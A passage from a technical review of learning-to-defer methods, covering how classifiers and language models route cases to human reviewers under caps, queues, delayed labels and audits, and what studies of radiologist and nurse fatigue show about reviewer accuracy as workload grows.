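Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They don't name the baseline in that sentence, but it is probably one-vs-all, because the gaps between the two methods in the table average about 9%. DeCCaF clearly beat one-vs-all in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, the top row, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, beating it in only 56% of tests. One-vs-all did no better than random assignment in three scenarios.

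The 25 tests in a scenario use the same team of analysts, so they show that the result is stable for that team, but only six teams were tested. The comparison also changes two things at once. DeCCaF uses a pooled expertise model and plans the whole batch together, while one-vs-all uses separate models and fills slots in order, the method that scored 1.55 on X and Y. Alves and colleagues credit the pooled model for the gain, but the two methods predicted about equally well which decisions an analyst would get right, so much of the gain may come from planning the batch. Testing DeCCaF's expertise model with the in-order rule would separate the two effects.

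Alves and colleagues also limited the classifier to about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so that the test would depend on how well each method modelled the analysts. In a real service, the classifier could decide any number of alerts, and people would see far fewer than 90% of them. The test is therefore better evidence about how to share work among people than about when to defer to them.

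In the two scenarios where false alarms carried the least weight, both methods' predictions of who would be right ranked decisions worse than chance. One likely reason is that there were few missed frauds to learn from. In the first of these scenarios, with 5% of honest applications flagged, analysts missed a fraud on only 0.3% of alerts, or about nine times in each analyst's 2,900 past decisions. After re-weighting, those few misses make up almost half of the total weighted error, so the expertise model has to learn mostly from them. DeCCaF still beat random assignment in 88% of tests when 15% of honest applications were flagged. Alves and colleagues suggest that such gains can come from choosing well which alerts the classifier keeps, because the classifier's scores were reliable.

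The team had already built a larger test set, *FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023), from the same applications. It simulates 50 analysts, including some who are more likely to wrongly reject older customers, some who rely heavily on the model's score and some who consider only a few details. A grid gives each analyst's cap for each batch. The 300 test scenarios vary the batch size, the share of cases sent to people, how evenly the work is spread and how many analysts are absent.

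Two of the settings used batches of 250 applications, with at most a fifth sent to people and nobody absent. In both, the model alone had a loss of 918. A rule that deferred cases based on the model's uncertainty cut the loss to 753 in one setting and 755 in the other. Two versions of a method that also modelled the analysts reduced it less, to between 780 and 789. Modelling individual reviewers doesn't guarantee a better result than a simple confidence rule, even on data built to test it.

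### A price for each reviewer

Another approach puts a fixed price on each reviewer during training. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, start from a finished classifier and train a deferral rule with this cost for sending case x to reviewer j:

c_j(x, y) = α_j · 1{reviewer j is wrong} + β_j

Here α_j is usually 1, and β_j is the cost of using reviewer j. They prove that their surrogate losses are consistent for any bounded cost of this kind. A further guarantee, realizable consistency, holds only when the cost is constant, which means setting α_j to 0 and ignoring the reviewer's mistakes. This makes little sense when the reviewers are people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* later extended the guarantee to costs based on reviewers' errors.

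Prices can reproduce the best assignment, as Wu and colleagues' theorem shows, but only if they match the day's cases. Suppose both reviewers can take 100 cases, and reviewer 1 has a price 10 points above reviewer 2's. On a day with 100 cases like X and 100 like Y, all the X cases go to reviewer 2 and all the Y cases to reviewer 1, which fills all of both reviewers' slots. On a day with 50 like X and 150 like Y, the same prices send 150 cases to reviewer 1 and leave 50 of reviewer 2's slots empty. The system could split the Y cases between them only if the price gap rose to 30 points, where the two reviewers tie on Y. Alves and colleagues similarly object that a constant price can't account for reviewers who work different shifts or take days off.

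These prices originally stood for computing time. In the experiments of *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, the "experts" were neural networks of different sizes, and larger ones had higher prices. With three experts, adding prices lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs from 78.7% to 76.4%, and on pictures of house numbers from 93.5% to 93.4%. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes the same kind of price as a common choice, again for fixed pre-trained models. Prices suit networks well because a larger network can take any number of cases if someone pays for the computing, but a radiologist with 20 slots left needs a limit on the number of cases.

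*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* handles changing rotas differently, by including the set of available experts in the input for each case and leaving absent experts out of the surrogate loss. This covers reviewers who are off shift, but a cap on the number of cases per reviewer also requires the system to track how many each available reviewer has already taken.

### Training for a target coverage

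The probabilistic method in the previous section builds each reviewer's workload limit into training, while *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) limits only the reviewers' total workload. Its gating network assigns each case to the classifier, one reviewer, or the classifier and one reviewer together, which gives seven options when there are three reviewers. When the classifier and a reviewer work together, another small network merges their answers.

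Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty for falling short of the target coverage:

β_k · max(0, target − average probability of choosing the classifier alone)²

If the target coverage is 60% and the average is 45%, the squared shortfall is 0.0225. If the average is 70%, the penalty is zero. The weight β_k grows at every training step k, so training concentrates on accuracy early and on reaching the target later. This is meant to avoid the jumps between 0% and 100% coverage that Nguyen and colleagues got from a fixed-weight penalty. The penalty applies only to shortfalls because Zhang and colleagues assume that people are usually more accurate than the classifier, so without a penalty almost every case would go to a person. The version published in 2026 describes the result as approximating the target coverage, so reviewers can still receive more cases than the target allows on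 a busy day.

Zhang and colleagues trained all methods under the same coverage limit and scored them by the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, out of 100. On photographs with three simulated reviewers, their method scored 88.9 and the best of five rivals scored 81.2. Its lead was smaller on chest X-rays (91.5 against 90.1) and on slides of colon tissue (88.9 against 87.9).

On the colon tissue, the system learned to choose the strongest pathologist, as Nguyen and colleagues' system did without workload limits. A limit on the total workload does not prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues removed this pathologist from the team, the area fell from 88.9 to 84.8. Much of the system's accuracy therefore depended on the person least likely to have time for every slide.

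In the photograph test, adding a third simulated reviewer helped a lot when that reviewer covered kinds of object that the other two often got wrong. The gains then levelled off as more reviewers were added, up to six. If each reviewer could take only a limited number of cases, extra reviewers would be useful even without new skills, because each would add capacity.

The target is also hard to change after training, as with the models that Okati and colleagues trained for a given cap. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of models trained for 20% and 60% coverage, the models gave visibly different accuracy–coverage curves. DeCCaF avoids this problem because it applies its caps after training.

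### Shares over the long run

DeCCaF learns how good each reviewer is from past records, then assigns cases in batches. Wu and colleagues' method assigns each case as it arrives. The service chooses a share of cases for each "agent", which can be a person or a model, such as 75% for the classifier and 25% for a radiologist. For each case, the system predicts each agent's chance of being right, assigns the case to an agent, observes whether the answer was correct and updates its prediction for that agent.

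To keep to the shares, it tracks a number Q for each agent, which Wu and colleagues call a virtual queue. No cases wait in it. It measures how far an agent has run ahead of their share. After each case, an agent's Q changes to max(0, Q + 1 − share) if they took the case and to max(0, Q − share) if they didn't. The next case goes to the agent with the highest value of

chance of being right − η · Q

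where η sets how strictly the system enforces the shares. The term η · Q plays the part of the shadow price, rising as an agent gets ahead and falling as they fall behind.

Wu and colleagues used η = 0.5 in most of their tests. With a 25% share for the radiologist, here is what happens after the radiologist takes a film and the classifier takes the next three:

| Films since the radiologist's last one | Radiologist's Q | Classifier's Q | Gain from review needed to send the next film to the radiologist |
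|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 37.5 points |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 12.5 points |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −12.5 points |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −37.5 points |

At this setting, the rule assigns films almost by turn. Even a film with a 30-point gain from deferral stays with the classifier if it arrives right after another deferral. Three films later, the radiologist gets the next one even if the classifier is 30 points more likely to be right on it. A smaller η makes the choice depend more on the film and less on whose turn it is, but lets the radiologist's count drift further from the target.

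The theory has the same trade-off. Regret is the number of extra errors compared with a policy that knew everyone's skills from the start. Wu and colleagues prove that over T cases the regret is at most ηT, plus the extra errors made while the system learns the agents' skills. At η = 0.5, this allows one extra error in every two cases, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for the setting they tested. At η = 0.01, it allows one in 100, but with two agents the virtual queues can grow to on the order of 200 cases.

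In the experiments, the method did better than random assignment with the same shares, on every dataset and at every share tested. One pair of agents was a person and a neural network labelling noisy photographs, and others were pairs of classifiers or pairs of language models. On medical images, where two classifiers from different hospitals each took half the cases, the error rate was about 23%. A benchmark with no caps on the agents' shares reached 16%, but that figure is optimistic because the benchmark learned the agents' skills from the test images, which a real system can't study in advance.

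Most of the main results concern two agents, where the best rule is to rank cases by gain, as with one reviewer and a classifier. Wu and colleagues report the same pattern with more agents. They also found that always using the current best estimates worked about as well as deliberately trying uncertain choices. They suggest this is because every agent with a share keeps getting cases, which provide evidence about their skill.

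The tests assume that the true answer arrives immediately after each decision, but in radiology it may take months or never come. The limit is also a share of the cases, so a 20% limit means 200 films on a day with 1,000 and 400 on a day with 2,000. This keeps a favoured radiologist from getting too large a share, but it doesn't cap the number of films on a busy day.

Waiting to assign cases in small batches can help here too. Using records of a bank's marketing calls, Wu and colleagues found that assigning 100 cases at a time led to slightly but consistently fewer errors than assigning them one by one. Very small batches made control of each reviewer's share of cases noisy, very large ones delayed learning, and sizes in between gave the fewest errors.

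### Hard cases and appraisals

A system that makes good use of reviewers' skills tends to give the best reviewer the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues worry that this could hurt that person's record. Reviewers' accuracy can be compared directly when cases are assigned at random, because everyone gets a similar mix. Once the system matches cases to people, the mixes differ, and employers who routinely evaluate analysts may give lower ratings to the ones the system relies on most.

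The distortion can be bad enough that an appraisal ranks two reviewers in the wrong order, even when the system assigns every case correctly. Suppose that in the first example reviewer 1 is right on 85% of cases like Y, instead of 90%, and everything else stays the same. The best assignment still sends Y cases to reviewer 1 and X cases to reviewer 2, with an expected 1.75 correct out of two. Reviewer 1's record then shows 85% accuracy and reviewer 2's shows 90%, but on an equal mix of both kinds, reviewer 1 would score 90% and reviewer 2 only 75%.

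If a manager adjusted each score for difficulty by comparing the reviewer's accuracy with what the expertise model predicted for those cases, the model's mistakes would affect people's appraisals. In two of the six fraud scenarios, the model's predictions ranked decisions worse than chance.

Alves and colleagues instead propose regularly giving each reviewer some random cases and judging everyone on those. The random cases also give the system fresh training data. Without them, reviewer 2 would never see another case like Y, and the expertise model would keep its old estimate of 60% even if reviewer 2 had improved.

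In this example, decisions are right 82.5% of the time when cases are assigned at random, compared with 87.5% under the best assignment. Assigning a tenth of all cases at random would lower overall accuracy by half a percentage point. If each reviewer got 50 random cases, the measured gap between them would average 15 points, with a standard error of about 7. That is usually enough to show who is better, but a service would need several hundred cases per reviewer to tell apart two reviewers whose accuracy differs by 5 points.

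## What changes when cases arrive one at a time and wait in a queue?

The caps described so far apply to a day's batch or, as in Wu and colleagues' method, to a long-run share of the cases. In a working service, a deferred film joins a list and waits for a radiologist while new films keep arriving. The delay caused by adding a film to the list therefore depends on how many are already on it.

Suppose the classifier has an 80% chance of reading a film correctly, and a wrong reading carries a loss of 10. The expected loss from leaving the film to the classifier is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the radiologist is always right, the only losses from deferring are the radiologist's time and the delay, so the system should defer the film only if those total less than 2.

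The same kind of film can be worth deferring when the queue is short but not when it is long. Suppose a review takes ten minutes, and deferring a film adds a loss of 0.6 for the radiologist's time plus 0.4 for every ten minutes until its review ends. The loss is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for a film with no others ahead of it and 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 3 for a film behind five others. The system should defer this kind of film when at most two others are ahead, for a loss of 1.8 or less, and keep it when there are three or more.

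These penalties include the film's own wait but not the delay it causes other films. Any film that joins the list behind it before the list next empties waits up to ten minutes longer. If five do, the first film adds as much as 5 × 0.4 = 2 to their combined penalties. Counting that delay raises the first film's penalty from 1 to as much as 3, even though it went straight to the radiologist. A rule based only on the current length of the list therefore defers too many films just before a rush.

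Under a daily cap, one shadow price of reviewer time holds for the whole batch, but in a queue it rises with each deferral and falls with each finished review.

Adjusting the deferral threshold can't keep the queue stable and meet a safety standard if there are too few reviewers. If 100 films arrive every hour, 30 of them need a radiologist to keep missed findings below a safety limit, and the radiologists can read 25, the queue grows by five films an hour. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies this limit for models whose reliability drifts. Beyond a certain combination of arrivals and drift, no rule can meet the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. Below that point, the best rule shifts its threshold during periods of drift, letting the queue lengthen to limit some of the risk.

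### Posts that expire

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a deferral rule for social media posts that takes the queue into account. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or one for every 4 million posts.

The model runs in short periods, with at most one new post in each. The system sees the post's type, which can be any set of features such as the presence of a sensitive word, but not how harmful the post is. It removes the post if posts of that type do more harm than good on average, and otherwise keeps it up. It also decides whether to add the post to the review queue. At the end of the period, it picks one waiting post for review. The chance that the review finishes in that period depends on how many reviewers are working and how long posts of that type take to review. The reviewer sees the post's true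 harm and reverses the system's decision if it was wrong.

Each post has a limited lifetime, after which people stop viewing it. Suppose 30% of posts of some type do one unit of harm per period and the other 70% do one unit of good. If the system keeps them all up, it loses an average of 0.3 per post per period, or 30 over a lifetime of 100 periods. A review after ten periods cuts the loss to 3, while one after 100 periods doesn't reduce it.

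Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds on expected harm, removing posts above the upper one, keeping those below the lower one and sending the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds ignore changes in the number of posts and reviewers, and that expected harm is the wrong score for choosing which posts to review. If half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm and half do 0.1 units of good, the expected harm is zero, right at the borderline, but the average loss without review is only 0.05 per period. If 10% of another type do 5 units of harm and the rest do 1 unit of good, the expected harm is −0.4, further from the borderline, but the average loss is 0.5, so a reviewer's time is worth ten times as much on the second type.

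Their own rule admits a post to the queue when

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the average loss per period without review, ℓ is the post's lifetime and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how long the queue may get. The left side is the harm that a prompt review would prevent, scaled by β. The right side works as the shadow price, because the posts' waiting times add up to the same total as the queue lengths over all periods (Little's law). The rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. When reviewers go home, the queue lengthens and the rule admits fewer posts.

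For the next review, the system picks the oldest post of the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

### What the bounds say

Lykouris and Weng compare each policy with an ideal one that has the same reviewers but never makes a post wait. Suppose one post arrives every period, all of the same type, and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The ideal policy reviews half the posts immediately and incurs a loss on the other half. An AI-only policy incurs that loss on every post, so its total loss is twice as large.

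Relying only on people also fails. The queue grows by one post every two periods, so new posts soon reach the front after their lifetimes have ended, and the reviewers prevent almost no harm despite working full time.

In this example, the extra loss from either policy grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. With Lykouris and Weng's rule, it grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, so making lifetimes 100 times longer makes the bound on the extra loss only 10 times larger. They also prove that in some settings, no deterministic rule of a broad class can make the extra loss grow more slowly than the square root, even if the rule knows the average harm of every type. A fixed threshold that never sends some types to reviewers can do as badly as AI alone, because every arriving post might belong to one of those types.

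The bound gets weaker as the number of types increases. With thousands of types, each might have only one post waiting, so the rule would treat every queue as short even when the reviewers were swamped. Lykouris and Weng therefore group types that take about the same time to review and count all the waiting posts in each group. Their worst-case bound for this version grows with the lifetime to the power 2/3, so it becomes about 22 times larger when lifetimes are 100 times longer.

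### A simulation with changing staff

One simulation ran for 500,000 periods with two types of post. One type was mostly harmless and arrived in 20% of periods, and the other was close to borderline and arrived in 40%. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two worked for the next 1,000, and this cycle repeated. Nine reviewers could finish 0.45 posts per period and two could finish 0.1, so reviewers could finish an average of 0.38 posts per period while 0.6 arrived.

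With lifetimes of 500 periods, the extra loss of Lykouris and Weng's rule stayed close to zero, and all five alternatives did much worse. One alternative relied only on AI, one relied only on people, two always sent one particular type of case to people, and one sent the ideal share of each type for the current staffing without looking at the queue. When they varied the lifetime from 50 to 500 periods, the alternatives' extra loss generally grew in proportion to it.

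In these settings, AI alone loses about 79 units per period, compared with about 17 for the ideal policy. Sending every post to people leaves about 110,000 posts in the queue at the end. With the β that Lykouris and Weng use in their proof, their rule accepts a mostly harmless post into the queue when at most one post is waiting, and a borderline post when at most five are, so the queue never holds more than eight.

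The last alternative failed even though it was given the staffing and the best mix of posts. It fills the reviewers' time exactly, so they have no spare time to clear the backlog that builds up when many posts happen to arrive close together. In this test, Lykouris and Weng gave their rule the true distribution of harm for each type and used no real posts or reviewers.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

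*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies the same idea to answers from a large language model. The model answers each question 20 times, and the system takes the most common answer. The confidence level is the share of the 20 answers that match it, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The system uses this level and the length of the queue to decide whether to return the answer or send the question to an expert.

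Let h be the model's accuracy at that level and c the cost of a wrong answer. The best rule defers when

c · (1 − h) > M

where M is the cost of the review plus the expected rise in all future costs from having one more question in the queue. The system computes M by working backwards from the last question. Dividing by c turns the rule into an accuracy threshold, 1 − M/c, and the system defers any answer whose accuracy is below it.

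In the main tests, a wrong answer cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round, and the queue held at most eight. In the last round, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 | Never (the queue is full) |

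In the last round, the only delay that counts is the question's own wait. In earlier rounds, a deferral can also hold up later questions. The paper proves that the threshold never goes above 69%.

In a separate simulation with a higher penalty for errors, the team varied the expert's speed. When the expert had a 20% chance of finishing a question in each round, the average threshold was 27% and the system got 77.1% of questions right. When the expert finished one every round, the threshold rose to 88% and accuracy to 99.4%. Raising the penalty for waiting from 0.005 to 0.5 per round cut the share of deferred questions from 49.6% to 22.9% and lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 81.1%.

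### Selective feedback

Choosing a useful threshold requires knowing the model's accuracy at each confidence level. Only deferred questions provide this information, because nobody checks the answers the system returns directly. This problem, called selective feedback, is worse with a queue because the reviewers' labels arrive late.

A system that uses the plain average of past results can get stuck. Suppose the model is right 55% of the time at some level, so the system should defer those questions when the queue is empty. If the model happens to have been right on the first three that come back from the expert, which occurs one time in six, the average is 100%. The system then stops deferring questions at that level, so it receives no more labels for them and never corrects the estimate.

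*To Defer or Not to Defer?* tested such a system 100 times on each combination of three language models and three sets of questions. In every combination, runs that deferred less tended to have higher costs, with correlations between deferral and cost ranging from −0.95 to −0.85. For one model on mathematics problems, the extra cost was 11 in the luckiest run and 10,658 in the unluckiest.

### Underestimating the model on purpose

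The paper's remedy is to use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy. The estimate starts at 0% and is the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the labels so far. If the model has been right on 90% of the reviewed answers at some level, the formula gives these estimates for a run of 100,000 questions:

| Reviewed answers at this level | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
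| 20 | 34% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

When the estimate of the model's success rate is low, the system defers cases to reviewers, and their labels raise the estimate if the true rate is higher. If the true rate is 90%, the system stops deferring after at most about 115 reviews, because the estimate is then above 69%, the highest threshold the rule can use. It stops sooner if the queue is long.

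The paper bounds the regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best possible rule for the same queue. If the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the thresholds, the regret grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so each tenfold increase in questions adds about the same amount. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root, so 100 times as many questions lead to about 10 times the regret, and the regret per question falls to about a tenth. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do much better. These guarantees assume that the model's accuracy at each level never changes.

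The team tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions), with the correct answers from the datasets playing the expert. This is the regret after 100,000 questions for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, where one wrong answer costs 1:

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
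| Less cautious low estimate | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement taken as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learning that ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

The less cautious version gives up more quickly on levels that look safe, and it had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The fourth method learns nothing and assumes, for example, that 70% agreement among the answers means a 70% chance of being right. It beat the standard low estimate on NuminaMath because agreement was a fair guide to accuracy on that dataset. It failed badly on MedMCQA, since the model was right on only 79% of the questions where all 20 answers agreed.

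Ignoring the queue did little harm on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed help. On MedMCQA, the team also varied the expert's speed over 50,000 questions. When the expert finished a question every round, the less cautious method and the version of it that ignored the queue both had a regret of 42. When the expert had a 20% chance of finishing each round, the method's regret was 36, while the version that ignored the queue had a regret of 8,605 and its queue was full about half the time.

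The standard method can also be too cautious. On MedMCQA, with an even smaller model and two questions already waiting, it still deferred answers with up to 30% agreement halfway through the run, while the best rule deferred only those with 5% or less.

### Why optimism can fail

Lykouris and Weng first tried a remedy they call optimism, which overestimates the loss that a review could prevent. The method above instead underestimates the model's accuracy. Both make human review more likely for poorly understood cases, despite their opposite names. But in Lykouris and Weng's model, optimism can leave one type of post without any labels.

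In one example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Texts have a lifetime of 10,000 periods and videos 1,000. The reviewer finishes a post every two periods on average. For the first 5,000 periods only texts arrive, one per period. After that, 60% of posts are texts and 40% are videos.

The admission rule lets a few dozen texts wait but at most eight videos, because the texts' long lifetime makes each review valuable. The reviewer always takes the next post from the longer queue, which is always the text queue. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, about 38,000 videos arrived and the reviewer saw none. With no labels, the system's estimate of the videos' harm stayed at zero, so it kept them all up. Each video caused an average loss of 950 units over its lifetime, compared with 50 if the system had removed it.

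This doesn't happen in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* because the language model's answer is fixed and labels affect only the decision to defer. In content moderation, labels also determine whether the system keeps or removes the posts that nobody reviews. The optimistic rule counts a label's small value for the video itself but not its much larger value for the thousands of videos that follow.

Lykouris and Weng's solution is to request some labels purely for learning. When it is still uncertain whether a type of post does more harm than good, the system puts one post of that type into a special queue, which reviewers serve first. That queue never holds more than one post, so it can't occupy reviewers for long, and the number of posts that pass through it grows only logarithmically with the number of periods. In the simulation, this was enough to identify the videos as harmful early on.

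The advantage over plain optimism is largest when videos have intermediate lifetimes. If they expire very quickly, misjudging them does little harm, and if they last almost as long as texts, the optimistic rule reviews some anyway.

### Random audits

All of these methods stop requesting labels for a type of case once they have little uncertainty about it. If fraudsters then change tactics, or a new camera changes how the films look, the system gets no labels that would show the change. Random audits of the model's own decisions, which Nash and colleagues suggest for X-rays, avoid this because they continue for as long as the system runs. But most audits fall on cases where the system has little left to learn, so they yield less information per review than labels requested to resolve a specific uncertainty.

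*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies a fraud model that approves low-scoring payments, blocks high-scoring ones and leaves the rest to analysts. A payment's true label may arrive weeks later, when a customer disputes it. Deng proves that past audits alone can't establish the current error rate, because today's labels haven't arrived and the audit record would be the same whether today's automatic decisions were all right or all wrong. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how fast the error rate can change.

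Deng's method turns this assumption into a number by taking an upper estimate of the error rate from the audits and adding an allowance that grows with their average age. If the total is within the limit, the system may automate those decisions. For example, with a limit of 1%, an upper estimate of 0.7% and audits that are three months old on average, an allowance of 0.05 percentage points a month gives a total of 0.85%, so the system may automate the decisions. An allowance of 0.2 points a month gives 1.3%, so analysts keep the cases.

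Deng simulated audits on three public datasets in order of time, assuming no change in the error rate. The audits took up a large part of the analysts' work:

| Dataset | Decided automatically | Left to analysts | Extra work from audits | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

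With too few audits, evidence builds up more slowly and analysts must decide more cases themselves in the meantime. With too many, the audits add more work than the automation saves. In a queue, audits also immediately delay every case behind them, while their labels arrive only later. Managers of a service that is already behind will be tempted to cut audits first, which would leave them with the least evidence about the model when they rely on it most.

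### A fixed number of consultations

Reid and colleagues (2024) studied a limit on the total number of times the system may consult a person, without a queue. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes their approach as a contextual bandit with two options. A contextual bandit algorithm sees the details of each case, then chooses between options whose rewards are unknown. Here the options are to let the model answer or ask the person, and each consultation counts toward the limit.

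When cases arrive one at a time, the system still needs a shadow price high enough to make the budget last, as it does under a daily cap. If the stream of cases is stable, this price settles near a fixed value. Lykouris and Weng point out that in a queue the price has to change with the backlog. A budgeted consultation left over from Monday is also still available on Friday, whereas in a queue, an hour that a radiologist spends waiting for films is lost.

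Reid and colleagues also assume that the system learns the outcome of every decision, including the model's own. This is reasonable for the river-temperature forecasts, where a thermometer shows the next day whether the model was right, but selective feedback would be a problem with X-rays that only software has read.

### Reviewers who always see the truth

Both queue models assume the reviewer is always right. Lykouris and Weng's reviewers observe a post's exact harm, and the experts in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* always give the correct answer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows reviewers who make mistakes and cost something to consult, but it has no queue. Lykouris and Weng name reviewers of differing skill as an open problem.

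The assumption affects the cost of review. In the opening example, a radiologist who is right only 90% of the time adds an expected error cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Deferring therefore costs 2 even when the list is empty, the same as keeping the film.

Treating the reviewer's answers as the truth also affects what the system learns. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of yes/no cases, the reviewer is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, so the system estimates the classifier's accuracy at 74%, defers more than it should, and lengthens the queue. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the system can instead overestimate the classifier's accuracy.

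Both models also give reviewers the same speed and accuracy whether two cases are waiting or two hundred.

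## Can sending reviewers more cases make the results worse?

Sending a reviewer more cases makes the results worse if the reviewer's accuracy falls fast enough as the caseload grows. For example, the deferral rule then keeps sending films to a radiologist who no longer reads them better than the classifier would. The evidence on how fast accuracy falls is mixed. Radiologists make more serious errors late in very long shifts, but in two large studies of breast screening, readers' performance changed only slightly over sessions of 200 or 300 cases, and some of the change was an improvement.

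Some of the disagreement comes from studies that don't separate the effect of the number of cases from the effects of time of day and patient mix. A radiologist reading the day's 100th film at noon has also been at work for four hours and may be seeing different patients from those who came in at eight. A review cap controls only the number of films, so the most useful studies hold the time of day and the mix of patients constant.

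### The hundredth case in a session

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where a miss harms nobody. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies on the subject but only four from real workplaces, whose results conflict. Radar operators in the Second World War got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, while airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour did as well as those who stopped after 20 minutes.

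A trial in the English breast screening programme included 1,069,566 women and 360 expert readers. Two readers independently examined each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). As readers went through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they found did not change. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. In one arm of the trial, the two readers went through the same cases in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so a difference between early and late patients can't explain the result.

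In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway, adjusting for the time of day and the day of the week. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader clears.

| Position in the session | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
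| 10th case | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 150th case | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300th case | 82.4% | 96.8% |

Whether the radiologists got worse depends on how much each kind of error matters. Between the 10th and the 300th case, false alarms fell from 54 to 33 per 1,000 readings, and missed cancers rose from 0.60 to 0.74. The later readings had fewer errors in total, so they are worse only if missing one cancer is worse than 150 false alarms. The study could count a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it, so the true rise may be larger. Detected cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.4 per 1,000, and if the readers missed all of that difference, the threshold drops to 35 false alarms. A false alarm in Norway often leads only to a discussion between radiologists, so the later readings may well be worse overall.

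In both countries, readers became more reluctant to flag a case as the session went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers' threshold for calling a woman back changed, while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stayed the same. A fatigue curve reduces such changes to a single accuracy figure for each number of cases read. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes a curve that rises during a short warm-up and then falls. The English readers' results fit the rise but never showed the fall.

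They also set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. A reviewer working through a queue of deferred cases may not be able to do either, so the English result is weak evidence that a system can safely keep sending cases to a reviewer who would rather stop.

### Hours at work and the time of day

Errors do seem to be more common in very long shifts. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study that compared 8,062 preliminary reports by radiologists in training with the final versions. Major discrepancies appeared in 2% of reports from the last two hours of shifts longer than ten hours, and in 1% of earlier ones. In a second study in the review, of 2,922,377 examinations, major discrepancies were more common on longer and busier shifts and towards the end of a shift. In research summarised in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, errors peaked between the 10th and 12th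 hours.

The evidence on the time of day is much less consistent. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and others (2020), in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, whereas in the screening programmes it rose with each case. The workshop readers knew that no patient depended on them, and a change over one morning could come from the hour, the time since they started or the number of cases.

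Work outside such tests often shows no difference. Radiologists and trainees in *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* did not make significantly more errors on evening and night shifts than during the day. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, emergency reports needed slightly fewer corrections at night, but not significantly so. The radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, so the lighter load may have offset the late hour.

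The best attempt to separate fatigue from the time of day comes from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgent each call is. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) used the hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. At any moment calls reach the nurses essentially at random, so tired and fresh nurses take the same kinds of calls at the same hour. The team preregistered its predictions that tired nurses would fall back on their usual rating more often and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

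Tired nurses neither rated calls higher on average nor relied more on a favourite rating. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. Andersson and colleagues argue that many earlier reports of decision fatigue came from searching past records for patterns, with many possible ways to analyse them. But their test measured how nurses rated calls, and tired nurses could make more mistakes without either of these changes in their ratings.

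### Working faster

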